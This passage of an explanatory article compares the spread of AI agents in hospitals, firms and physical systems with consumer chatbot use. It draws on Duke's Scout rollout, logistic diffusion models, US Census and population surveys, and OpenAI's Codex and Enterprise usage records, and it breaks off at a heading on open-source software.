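# How fast AI agents spread into institutions and physical systems, compared with consumer use of AI

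## What is spreading, to whom, and how its speed is measured

The diffusion of artificial intelligence (AI) is the spread of its use through a population over time. AI has spread quickly among individuals and more slowly through hospitals, banks, government offices, vehicles and power grids. The size of that difference depends a good deal on what one counts.

A person can start using a chatbot, an AI system that answers in conversation and leaves the acting to the user, in about a minute. OpenAI's *Start using ChatGPT instantly* (2024) announced that new users would not need an account to use its chatbot. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf by using tools, files or other software. Before a hospital lets one act on patient records, it has to agree a contract with the vendor, test the software on its own patients, decide which records the agent may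 open or change, and name someone who answers for errors. The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, has put much of this into guidance written with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and clinicians' group. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*, the guidance recommends strict access controls, local validation and a named party responsible for monitoring. But Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New guidance on responsible use of AI*, describe it as unclear who in the US has to set the rules, validate the models and pay when things go wrong.

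Such steps took about ten months for Scout, a tool at Duke University's health system that answers a clinician's question about one patient's record. It cites the source of each claim but does not diagnose or recommend treatment. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Duke ran a randomised trial from September to December 2025 and that its security office reviewed the software from January to April 2026. On 9 July, 8,306 clinicians' accounts became eligible for access, subject to a course of about 11 minutes. In the next 29 days, 1,768 people used Scout for the first time, equal to about a fifth of the eligible accounts, compared with 867 in the previous ten months, when access came only through the trial and a limited launch. Duke's path was easier than most because its own innovation institute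 built the tool, so it had no vendor to negotiate with.

### Chatbots and agents

Researchers disagree on what an agent is. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, sets four requirements for inclusion rather than choosing among the definitions. The system must do most of a task without continuous human input. It must pursue a high-level goal, which in practice means making at least three tool calls on its own. It must be able to change its surroundings through write access to a computer, "rather than merely conversing with users". It must also handle loosely specified, unfamiliar tasks.

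These requirements affect which products are counted as agents. Scout plans and runs several searches through a patient's chart, but it returns text to the clinician, so it would fail the write-access requirement. Hyperscribe, an agent that turns the audio of a consultation into structured updates in the patient's chart, meets that requirement but would still fall outside the index, which excludes products built for a single field. Both count under the broader definition of an agent as anything that carries out multi-step tasks with tools on someone's behalf. Agents are also hard to separate from chatbots, because 12 of the 30 products in the index are chat applications with tools attached, so one subscription can cover both uses.

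For an institution, the part of adopting an agent that takes the most work is giving it write access. A chatbot mostly does harm when a person acts on its answer, whereas an agent can do harm directly, as Staufer and colleagues note, so somebody has to check the agent's work in advance. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports that twenty clinicians spent 919 hours over five months writing and checking standards, against which the developers tested seven successive versions of the agent, Hyperscribe. Some of the researchers work for the vendor, so their conclusion that this oversight works well should be treated with caution. There is less reason to doubt the hours, which a vendor would hardly want to exaggerate.

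Hospitals also limit what an agent can do once it is in place. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of the technology, describes the dominant arrangement in health care as read-only access or templated actions that a clinician confirms. An "agent" in a hospital may thus have less freedom than one a consumer runs at home on a similar model.

### Who is adopting

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that AI will spread over decades, as earlier technologies did, and divides the process into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a decision by a person, team or firm to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises. The essay counts use as adoption, but not availability, because a company can make a program available to a billion people overnight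 without changing how any of them work.

Organisations use AI in two broad kinds of work. An institutional process is work done under formal rules, records and accountability, such as a loan approval, a diagnosis or a benefit claim. A physical process is work that machines do in the physical world, such as driving, manufacturing or running a power grid. Many activities are both, such as a driverless taxi service, which needs a permit to operate its vehicles. Using AI in a physical process has the added cost of building, buying or refitting the machine.

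The usual comparison, between people with chatbots and institutions with agents, changes two things at once.

| | Chatbot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer | A person asks about a symptom | A person has a browser agent book a trip |
| Institution | A hospital gives its staff a chat assistant | A hospital lets software write into patients' charts |

The top left and bottom right cells differ in both user and product, so comparing them can't show whether the user or the product explains a difference in speed. That requires evidence from the other cells. If institutions have also been slow to adopt chatbots, the delay has something to do with institutions. If consumers have also been slow to adopt agents, the product is at least part of the cause, perhaps because people don't trust agents with their money or have little for them to do.

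Some of the evidence already suggests that some of the delay comes from the user. In *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey across several regions, 86% of respondents in education in the European Union used AI, while only 22% said that their organisation had adopted it. Both figures cover the same people and the same general kind of tool, but the second depends on the organisation's decision rather than the individual's. Scout is consistent with this, since Duke took ten months over a tool that mostly reads. But one hospital system and one survey don't show how much longer Duke would have needed for an agent with write access, and that extra time is the part of the delay due to the product.

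### Breadth and depth of use

Use can grow in breadth or depth in any of the four cells. Breadth, which economists call the extensive margin, is the share of people or organisations that use a technology at all. Depth, or the intensive margin, is how much of a user's work the technology does. Economists adapt these terms slightly when they compare countries. Comin and Mestieri's *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption* defines the extensive margin as the date a country first adopts a technology, and the intensive margin as the number of units it adopts relative to the size of its economy.

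The two measures can give opposite impressions of the same technology. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a finding that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use covered only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Companies show a similar pattern. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of records from ChatGPT's business version, concludes that "adoption is only the beginning of deployment".

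Over longer periods, breadth and depth have moved in different directions. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) uses two centuries of data to show that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon a new technology arrives, but falling further behind in how much of it they eventually use. This bears on the claim in the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) that AI is diffusing faster than any earlier general-purpose technology (one with uses across most of the economy, like electricity). The report notes that the internet took 20 years to reach lower-income countries, while middle-income countries supplied half of ChatGPT's traffic after six months. This is good evidence that a chatbot arrived early, but it is a poor guide to depth and doesn't measure the spread of agents. It also compares arrival in one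 group of countries with a share of traffic from another.

### The logistic curve

Breadth of use tends to follow an S-shaped path, slow at first, then steep, then slow again as the remaining non-users run out. The standard formula for it is the logistic curve:

f(t) = 1/(1 + exp(-r(t - t0)))

Here f(t) is the share of eventual users who have adopted by time t. The midpoint t0 is the date when half of them have adopted and adoption is fastest. The rate r sets how steep the curve is. While the share is small, it grows by a factor of about exp(r) each year, so it triples each year if r = 1.1 and grows by about 25% if r = 0.22.

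The rate r also determines how long the spread takes. The share reaches 10% when exp(-r(t - t0)) equals 9, which is ln(9)/r, or 2.197/r, before the midpoint. The curve is symmetric, so the share reaches 90% the same amount of time after the midpoint, and the rise from 10% to 90% takes 4.39/r.

Suppose consumers have r = 1.1 and t0 = 2 years, and institutions have r = 0.22 and t0 = 12 years. With these invented numbers, consumers need 4 years to get from 10% to 90%, and institutions need 20.

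| Share reached | Consumers | Institutions | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | year 0 | year 2 | 2 years |
| 50% | year 2 | year 12 | 10 years |
| 90% | year 4 | year 22 | 18 years |

The last column is the diffusion lag, the time between two groups reaching the same share of use. For a share p it equals the distance between the midpoints plus (1/r_inst - 1/r_cons) × ln(p/(1 - p)), where the subscripts stand for institutions and consumers. The second term is zero at the 50% mark, because ln(1) = 0, and at other shares only if the two rates are equal. With equal rates the lag is the same at every share, so an observer could measure it over the first tenth of adopters and use it to predict when the last will adopt. If institutions have the lower rate, the lag grows as p rises. Somebody who saw institutions reach 10% two years behind consumers, and expected them to finish two years behind as well,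 would be wrong by 16 years.

The gap also changes over time when it is measured in percentage points instead of years. On the same two curves, consumers lead by 40 points in year 2, by about 79 in year 5 and by 10 in year 22. The lead in points shrinks in the second half of the process while the lag in years keeps growing. A single figure for the gap therefore means little without the level of use or the date at which it was measured, and the lag in first use has to be kept separate from the lag in completion. *AI as Normal Technology* makes a related distinction between early adoption and a later stage of adaptation.

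The formula describes breadth (how many adopt a technology) but not depth (how much each adopter uses it). *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, which covers about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries, reports that technologies do not follow a logistic path once the measure includes depth. This matters for agents because an organisation can keep giving an agent more work for years after adopting it, and a count of adopters would miss that increase.

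### Why early data predict the ceiling badly

In the formula above, the curve always ends at 100% because f is a share of eventual users. It doesn't show how many eventual users there will be, which is usually what people care about. Replacing the 1 in the numerator with a ceiling L makes f a share of the whole population, but L then has to be estimated. Fitting the curve to the first few years of data may not give a reliable estimate.

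*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why this fails. On a logistic curve, the speed of growth at any moment is r × f × (1 - f/L), where f is the current level of adoption and L is its ceiling. When f is small beside L, the last factor is close to 1, so growth is nearly exponential at rate r. Early data therefore contain information about r but almost none about L. For example, suppose two technologies both start at 1% of the population with r = 0.7, but one has a ceiling of 30% and the other 90%. After two years they stand at 3.7% and 3.9%, a difference few surveys could detect. After ten years they stand at 29% and 83%.

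Better surveys would not fully solve the problem, because late adopters may differ from early ones. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics in populations split into groups of 10% and 90%, with different immunity and incubation periods in each. The two case curves were indistinguishable for 18 days and then diverged sharply, because the early cases had come from the smaller group. If the first organisations to adopt agents are software firms with tidy data and few regulators, we may be unable to infer anything about hospitals from their adoption curve.

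Fitted curves also tend to put the ceiling too low. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, reports that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as their constraints allow. Noisier data make this bias worse. The review mentions the view that no estimate of the ceiling is trustworthy before the curve's midpoint. Sandberg and colleagues cite a peer-reviewed forecast from July 2020 that put the eventual total of COVID-19 infections at 14.12 million. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times that. They suggest treating a ceiling fitted before the midpoint as a lower bound, or as an upper bound if there is reason to expect strong resistance soon after growth starts. Institutional AI could plausibly be either case. Forecasts are much more reliable when the ceiling is known independently, as it is for a technology that every hospital will eventually have to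 install. Nobody has such a number for agents, and some offices may never hand over decisions that the law reserves for a person.

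## What surveys of people and firms show

### Use among adults

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have asked Americans aged 18 to 64 about generative AI every quarter since August 2024, through the online Real-Time Population Survey. Generative AI includes chatbots and some other tools that produce text, images, audio or video on request. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) puts the share who used it outside their jobs at 54.8% in the second quarter of 2026, up from 45.9% a year earlier.

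The first two rows of the table below come from two companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026) and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026). The other rows come from the FRED Blog post *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which uses data from the same survey.

| Measure | Third quarter of 2024 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
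| Adults who use it for any purpose | 44.6% | 61.8% |
| Workers who use it for their jobs | 33.3% | 45.2% |
| Workers who used it for their jobs in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours in which it assisted | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours that it saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

A saving of 2.2%, averaged over all workers, is about 53 minutes in a 40-hour week. Averaged over only the people who used generative AI that week, it is a little over two hours each. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026) bases its estimates on users' answers about how many more hours the same work would have taken without the technology, in brackets from less than one hour to more than four. These answers are guesses, because nobody did the same work without AI, and they don't show what people did with the time they saved.

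An online survey might exaggerate the use of an online product. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) describe how they guard against this. The roughly 5,000 respondents in each round come from a commercial panel of about 15 million people, which is not a random sample of the country. The researchers select invitees to match the population on age, education, income and other traits, and then weight the answers. The results agree with government surveys on several things the sampling did not target, such as hours worked and job tenure. More directly, their estimate of ChatGPT use agrees with a survey that chose home addresses at random and included people without internet access.

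A second survey, by Pew Research Center (2026), supports the 57.9% usage rate that Bick and colleagues found for the first quarter of 2026. Pew found that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, but it included people over 64, of whom only 23% used one. Weighting Pew's three younger age groups by their rough size in the population gives about 56%.

Pew's estimate of growth is less certain than its latest figure. The 2024 figure was 33%, but that year Pew asked only people who had heard at least a little about chatbots, and it asked whether they had "ever used" one. Some of the 16-point rise since then may come from the change in the question. The economists' series rose 13 points between the third quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2026, which suggests that most of Pew's rise is real.

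In Pew Research Center's survey, 67% of non-users thought it unlikely that they would use a chatbot in the next 12 months, while 16% thought it somewhat likely and 5% very likely. If everyone in the last two groups started, use would rise from 49% to about 60%, which gives a rough idea of the ceiling on consumer use. Among non-users, 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason for not using chatbots, and 54% gave worry about personal information. Only 29% gave not knowing how, so making chatbots easier to use would not win over most non-users.

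ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide, over 100 million of them paying, according to figures from a press briefing on 2 December 2026 reported in Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). It had passed one billion weekly users only in August, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. These are OpenAI's own counts, and they include anyone who visits at least once in a week.

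### How much of the work

Bick and colleagues also measured depth of use task by task. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks in that worker's occupation and asked which ones the worker did and which ones generative AI regularly helped with. Nearly 14,000 workers answered between August 2025 and May 2026.

In a summary on the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's site (2026), the economists call adoption "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use generative AI. But among people who do a given task, the share who use AI for it reaches 50% in fewer than 3% of tasks and 70% in none.

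The jobs at the low end of the ranking involve either physical work or desk work with sensitive records. No respondent reported using generative AI to drive a truck, collect specimens from patients or assist with a medical procedure. Only 16.8% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants used it, although a common method of scoring jobs by what AI could do predicts 61%. The economists suggest that privacy rules and the consequences of errors explain gaps like this, though they also mention that clerical workers may have modest technical skills. Workers with more freedom over how they do their jobs tended to use it more than the scores predict. Among special education teachers, 70.9% used it, about double the prediction. Both groups have access to the same free chatbots, so the difference has more to do with the job and its rules than with the software.

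### Use among firms

The Census Bureau asks US employers about AI every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The sample of about 1.2 million businesses is split into six panels, and each business gets the questions once every 12 weeks for a year. From November 2025 to February 2026, the Bureau added a longer questionnaire, which Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. They found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or accounting. The share was 32% when firms were weighted by employment, so that a firm with 1,000 workers counted a hundred times as much as a firm with ten.

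Most adopters (57%) used AI in three or fewer business functions. The most common were sales and marketing (52% of adopters), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Distribution, production and sourcing came last, according to a poster by Bonney and colleagues on the same data. These functions are the closest to physical processes, and mistakes in them can stop deliveries. About 117,000 businesses responded, which makes random error small, but they were only about 10% of those asked, and nobody knows whether the rest use AI more or less.

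AI adoption differs widely between sectors. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, reports rates by sector for late 2025 from both the Census survey and the Real-Time Population Survey.

| Sector | Firms using AI | Workers using generative AI for their jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 37% | 70% |
| Professional services | 33% | 62% |
| Finance | 30% | 63% |
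| Real estate and rental | 24% | 58% |
| Wholesale trade | 13% | 48% |
| Accommodation and food | 8% | 21% |

The sectors fall in nearly the same order in both columns, which suggests that the kind of work affects AI use by both employers and employees. But in every sector the share of workers is at least about twice the share of firms, and in wholesale trade it is nearly four times. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* shows that agriculture, transport and construction also trail in the Census data.

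A change in the Bureau's survey question suggests that more manufacturers use AI in the office than on the factory floor. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about any business function. Allen finds that the new wording more than doubled the rate among manufacturers, from under 5% to about 12%. Among professional firms it raised the rate by about half, from roughly 23% to 33%. A law firm produces its service by writing, so the old question already covered much of its chatbot use.

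Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's copy of the Census figures, shows that use has since risen from 17.3% of firms nationally in the first half of November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. Firms had expected it to reach only about 22% by the autumn. The rate in health care and social assistance was 27.6%, although nursing and residential care facilities used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care. These figures count a clinic that drafts letters with a chatbot as a user, so the sector can lead in AI use and still be slow to adopt agents that update patients' records.

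Large firms were also more likely to use AI than very small ones. Willison (2026) calculates in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI by early October, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four.

The results after 4 October are harder to interpret, because an executive order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" in its question with "Super Intelligence". Kent Applied gives 24.2% and 25.0% for the first two surveys with the new wording. The share of firms that said they did not know rose from 9.6% to 13.9% when the wording changed, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. The small dip in the first of those surveys is therefore weak evidence that use fell.

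These series give a rough estimate of how far firms lag behind adults in using AI. If adoption follows a logistic curve and every firm and every adult eventually uses AI, the curve's rate r is the yearly change in ln(f/(1 - f)), where f is the share of users. For firms, this quantity rose from -1.56 to -1.12 in the 46 weeks to 4 October, so r is about 0.5. For adults using generative AI for any purpose, it rose from 0.24 to 0.48 in the six months to May 2026, so r is also about 0.5. At that rate, firms would need a little over three more years to get from 24.6% to the 61.8% that adults had reached in May, which would put them there about three and a half years after adults.

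That estimate depends heavily on the period measured and the ceiling assumed for firms. Over the whole period since August 2024, the adults' rate is closer to 0.4. If the ceiling for firms is 50%, they will never reach 61.8%. The estimate also covers any use of AI, so it doesn't apply to agents. It does suggest that firms are not currently falling further behind people in breadth of use.

The pattern is similar outside the United States. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found that 20.3% of firms in its member countries used AI in 2025, according to Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026). The share was 52.1% among firms with at least 250 workers. Rates were low in construction, transport, warehousing, hotels and restaurants. Cloud computing, which also needs no new machines on site but has been on sale for much longer, was in use at 54.6% of all firms. The OECD expects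 more than 80% of large firms to use AI by 2030, but only about 45% of firms overall, unless governments do more to support adoption.

### How 18%, 41% and 78% can all be right

Respectable surveys available at the end of 2025 put the share of American business that had taken up AI at 18%, 41% and 78%. Allen compares the three figures.

| Survey | Who answers | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
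| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Someone at the firm | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 18% of firms |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers | Generative AI for one's job | 41% of workers |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty (Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta) | Senior executives | Any of seven kinds of AI, including robotics and machine learning | Firms employing 78% of the labour force |

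Adoption rates for the same economy can differ partly because they measure different things. For example, an economy might have 99 shops with ten workers each and one company with 2,700. If the company and 17 of the shops use AI, 18% of firms have adopted it. Those 18 firms employ 2,870 of the 3,690 workers, or 78%. If half of their staff and a tenth of the staff elsewhere use AI, 41% of all workers use it.

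In the US, about 95% of firms have fewer than 50 employees but provide only 27% of jobs, while the 0.9% of firms with 250 or more employees provide 56%. Allen concludes that differences in the unit and the sample are probably the biggest reason the surveys disagree.

The Census figures suggest that weighting by employment explains less of the gap than Allen allows. The one big employer in the invented economy uses AI, but most big employers in the Census survey did not. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 37% used AI in spring 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Weighting the Census answers by employment therefore raises the result only from 18% to 32%, which leaves 46 points of the original 60-point gap unexplained. The executive survey also supports this conclusion, since its unweighted result is still 69%.

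The wording of the questions explains part of the remaining gap. Executives saw a list of seven technologies, including autonomous vehicles and image processing, and a firm that used any of them counted as an adopter. Counting only text generation with large language models, the software behind chatbots, lowers the share from 78% to 54%. That is still far above the Census Bureau's 32%, even though the Bureau asks about all kinds of AI.

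The remaining difference probably has to do with who answers, since senior people use the technology more than their staff do. Bick and colleagues found that 71.9% of managers used generative AI for work in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 45.2% of all workers. Allen adds that executives may now feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. The Census survey, on the other hand, may undercount AI use, because about one respondent in ten didn't know whether the firm used AI, and others may have thought the question was only about serious projects.

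There is fairly direct evidence that firms' answers miss some AI use. Bonney and colleagues found that firms with 41% of employment reported in the Census survey that their workers used AI in their tasks. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs. Both figures could be exactly right only if everyone at those firms used it and nobody elsewhere did, which can't be the case, since only 16% of occupations have adoption rates above 70%. The two surveys cover slightly different populations (the Census one leaves out government, for example), but the simplest explanation is that many people use chatbots at work and whoever fills in the Census form doesn't know.

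The 41% is therefore a poor measure of adoption by institutions, because workers can use a chatbot without their employer deciding anything. The Census figure is a better measure of employers' decisions, though somewhat too low. The executives' figure is an upper limit on how many people work where some form of AI is in use.

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. Although 69% of the executives' firms used AI, the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over three years. According to 24 Chasa's *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026), a revised version of the paper from October puts use at 78% of firms and the effect on annual productivity growth at only 0.2%. That article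 also promotes a training course, so the new figures are best treated as provisional.

### Agents

None of the headline figures so far separates agents from chatbots. The Census Bureau lists "virtual agents" and voice recognition among its examples of AI, but a firm that answers yes doesn't say which kind it uses.

A Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 small-business owners who have been through the bank's training programme distinguishes agents from other AI tools. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that 86% of the owners who used AI relied on standalone chatbots and 54% on AI features in software they already had, while 18% used "agentic AI" and 12% had something built for them. It is unclear from the article whether the 18% is a share of AI users or of all the owners.

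The same owners, surveyed in the same two weeks of August 2026, were nearly five times as likely to use a chatbot as an agent, so the gap doesn't come from comparing different people. Most of these small firms have no compliance department, so formal approval can't explain much of the gap either. Part of the reason must be something about agents themselves, such as their cost, their novelty or the work of setting them up.

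The levels are less reliable than the comparison, because graduates of a business course are hardly typical and Goldman Sachs has an interest in showing that they do well. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of the owners surveyed used AI, several times the Census Bureau's rate for small firms. Only 15% of them had fully integrated it into their core operations. The survey's categories also overlap. It counted accounting software's "AI Agents" as a feature of existing software, so the 18% may leave out some owners who use agents.

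Other business surveys report high numbers because they count any past use of AI. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* (2026) reports that 88% of small and medium-sized firms have used AI, but that includes firms that tried it once, and only 44% use it frequently. A commercial survey that asked whether a firm had "used agents" would overstate regular use even more, because a single pilot project would count as a yes.

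Consumers have also been slower to take up agents than chatbots, although the evidence is thinner. In September 2026 OpenAI said that ChatGPT Work and Codex, its products for office tasks and programming, had more than 35 million weekly users, according to Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). That is about 3% of the number who used ChatGPT, and many of the 35 million were presumably at work. OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, act without waiting for a prompt and can browse websites on a remote computer. Mediasat reports that OpenAI first offered them only on its Pro plans and some business plans, and didn't open them to subscribers on its $20-a-month plan until December. It is therefore too early to tell whether ordinary users don't want such agents or have had little chance to try them.

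### The comparison with computers and the internet

The claim that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer (PC) or the internet comes largely from Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), the economists who run the Real-Time Population Survey. They compared the share of people using each technology the same number of years after its first mass-market product. By late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, overall adoption of generative AI had been faster than that of PCs or the internet, but adoption at work had been only as fast as that of the PC.

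The evidence supports the claim well for how many people use AI, but much less for how heavily they use it. Even in the latest data, AI use accounts for only 6.3% of work hours. Someone who asks a chatbot one question counts as a user just as much as someone who bought an office PC in the 1980s, usually with particular work in mind.

The costs were also very different. Adopting a PC meant buying an expensive machine, and getting online meant paying for a connection as well. ChatGPT was free and ran on equipment that most people already owned, so the earlier spread of PCs, smartphones and the internet partly explains its speed. The result for work is more surprising than the overall one, because PCs spread through workplaces as fast as ChatGPT did four decades later, even though employers had to buy them first.

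Facebook is a fairer comparison for ChatGPT than the PC is, because both are free online services. ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years, while Facebook took eight and a half to reach a billion users, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. ChatGPT spread faster here too, but it had an advantage because far fewer people were online when Facebook started in 2004. The PC may still be the better precedent for an agent that an institution connects to its own records, because the institution again has to spend money and reorganise work before anyone can use it.

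## What usage records show about agents

Most surveys group agents with chatbots, but the companies that sell agents can count their use directly. Each request leaves a record of the account, the time, the tools the agent called and how long it ran. Researchers can run an automated classifier over the requests to estimate what people delegate, without anyone reading the messages. Surveys can't capture much of this, since few people know how long an agent worked for them on a given day.

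These records cover only the people who use the product, so they can't give an adoption rate for a whole population. They also leave out rival products, so a bank that runs its agents on another company's model looks the same in OpenAI's data as a bank that has no agents. Results are mostly missing too, because the log of an agent writing a program doesn't show whether anyone ever ran it.

### Codex

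Codex is OpenAI's agent for programming and, increasingly, other office work. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, compared its use among people on personal plans, people on business plans and OpenAI's own staff. Weekly users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. The table covers the weeks up to 11 June.

| Measure | Personal plans | Business plans | OpenAI staff |
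|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | under 1% | 17.3% | nearly all |
| Codex's share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two tasks at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a "skill" that week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

The 17.3% is a share of active users, meaning anyone who used either ChatGPT or Codex, rather than all employees. Tokens are the fragments of text a language model reads and writes, and output tokens measure how much it writes. A skill is a reusable set of instructions for a recurring job, such as a team's rules for its monthly report.

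Agents generate many more tokens than chatbots because the software calls the model again at each step of a task. The first two rows imply that the average Codex user on a personal plan generated at least 20 times as many tokens in Codex as the average personal user did in ChatGPT. On business plans, the ratio is about ten. A small share of users can therefore generate a large share of tokens.

The same thing happens within a single occupation. Codex produced 26.8% of output tokens for the average engineer on a business plan, but 88.3% for all those engineers combined. Among legal staff, the figures were 1.9% and 17.6%. Johnston and colleagues explain that most of the difference comes from people who don't use Codex at all. A company could therefore truthfully report that agents generate most of its AI output even if most of its staff have never used one.

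People also seem to be giving Codex longer tasks. In December 2025, 2.1% of Codex users on personal plans sent at least one request that an AI model estimated, from its wording, would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026 the share was 25.6%. These figures come from a small sample of users who had let OpenAI train on their data. Part of the rise may reflect more frequent use, since someone who sends more requests in a month is more likely to include a long one. The estimates don't show how often the agent succeeded.

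### Whether organisations are ahead of consumers

Organisations appear to lead consumers in using agents, although consumers usually lead in using chatbots. Some of the organisations' lead comes from how the groups are defined.

Employers pay for everyone on a business plan, while the personal group includes people with free accounts who open ChatGPT a few times a month. OpenAI's later figures for ChatGPT imply that about one user in twelve pays. If the proportion among personal users was similar in June, and every personal Codex user was paying, then at most about 12% of paying individuals used Codex. This calculation is rough because it combines figures from different months, and the paying total may include business accounts. It still suggests that payment could explain much of the gap between personal users (under 1%) and business users (17.3%).

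The lower half of the table supports this. Organisations lead mainly in the share of people who use Codex. Codex users on personal and business plans use it in much the same way. About two-thirds of each group never ran two tasks at once, and the shares using skills were within five percentage points of each other.

Many people on personal plans are also using Codex for work. Johnston and colleagues classified users by their most common kind of request. Their categories add up to nearly 60% of Codex users on personal plans mainly developing software, and only about 8% mainly using it for personal matters such as hobbies or household finances. The classifier counted all software development as developer work, even building a game for fun. On business plans, about two-thirds of Codex users mainly developed software. So the comparison is largely between programmers whose employers pay and a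 general public that mostly doesn't program.

The study also treats Codex as the agent and ChatGPT as the chatbot, so it probably misses some use of agents by consumers. For example, a person who has ChatGPT browse several websites and compare prices counts as a chatbot user. In the week before 11 June, 21.9% of exchanges in ChatGPT used at least one external tool, compared with 60.3% in Codex.

OpenAI employs or pays all six researchers, and outsiders can't check the counts. The company benefits from evidence of rapid growth but has little to gain from reporting that fewer than one in a hundred individual users run its main agent. That low figure is therefore easier to believe than the broader claim that Codex is changing how people organise their work.

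Business accounts are also limited evidence about institutional processes. An analyst who asks Codex to tidy a spreadsheet counts as much as a bank that lets it change customers' records. The study shows that employees of paying organisations use agents more than the general public does, but not that their employers have put agents in charge of anything important.

### Growth inside companies

Records from ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, show how much growth came from new customers and how much from heavier use by existing ones. According to *How Organizations Use AI*, total output tokens grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and nearly fourfold among firms that had adopted the product by June 2025. Because those firms accounted for all use in June 2025, their heavier use made up about half of the total increase.

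Use began growing faster in early 2026 among firms that had adopted at very different times. If growth depended only on each firm's slow learning, it should have picked up at different times for older and newer customers. The common timing suggests a cause that reached all of them at once, such as better models. Or newer models may have written more per request, which would raise the token count without more work getting done.

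Agents contributed little to the growth up to March, because ChatGPT and other conversational tools still produced the overwhelming majority of tokens. By June, Codex produced 63.3% of the tokens on business plans. The two studies cover slightly different customers because only the Codex study includes the plan for smaller businesses, which may have relied on Codex earlier. But Johnston and colleagues describe Codex's majority as only weeks old. Agents probably overtook chatbots as a source of tokens in these organisations within a few months.

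American public companies that adopt ChatGPT Enterprise are much larger than those that don't. The median adopter had revenue of about $2.3 billion and 2,934 employees in 2024, compared with about $210 million and 424 employees for other public companies. Adopters had also spent more per employee over the years on research and on selling and administration, which the researchers treat as a sign of organisational capability. The link between adoption and spending on selling and administration is no longer statistically significant when they exclude technology and other research-heavy sectors.

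Firms with more property, plant and equipment per employee were less likely to adopt, other things being equal. The difference almost disappears when firms are compared within narrowly defined industries, so it seems to reflect the type of business more than how much machinery a firm has relative to its competitors. The study can't show what share of public companies had adopted because, to protect commercial information, OpenAI released only a random sample of its customers. Some firms counted as non-adopters may use a competitor's product.

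Larger firms are more likely to buy ChatGPT Enterprise, but those that buy it have fewer weekly users per employee than smaller buyers do. A big company can sign a contract long before most of its departments find a use for the product, so purchase rates overstate large firms' lead in use.

### Open-source software

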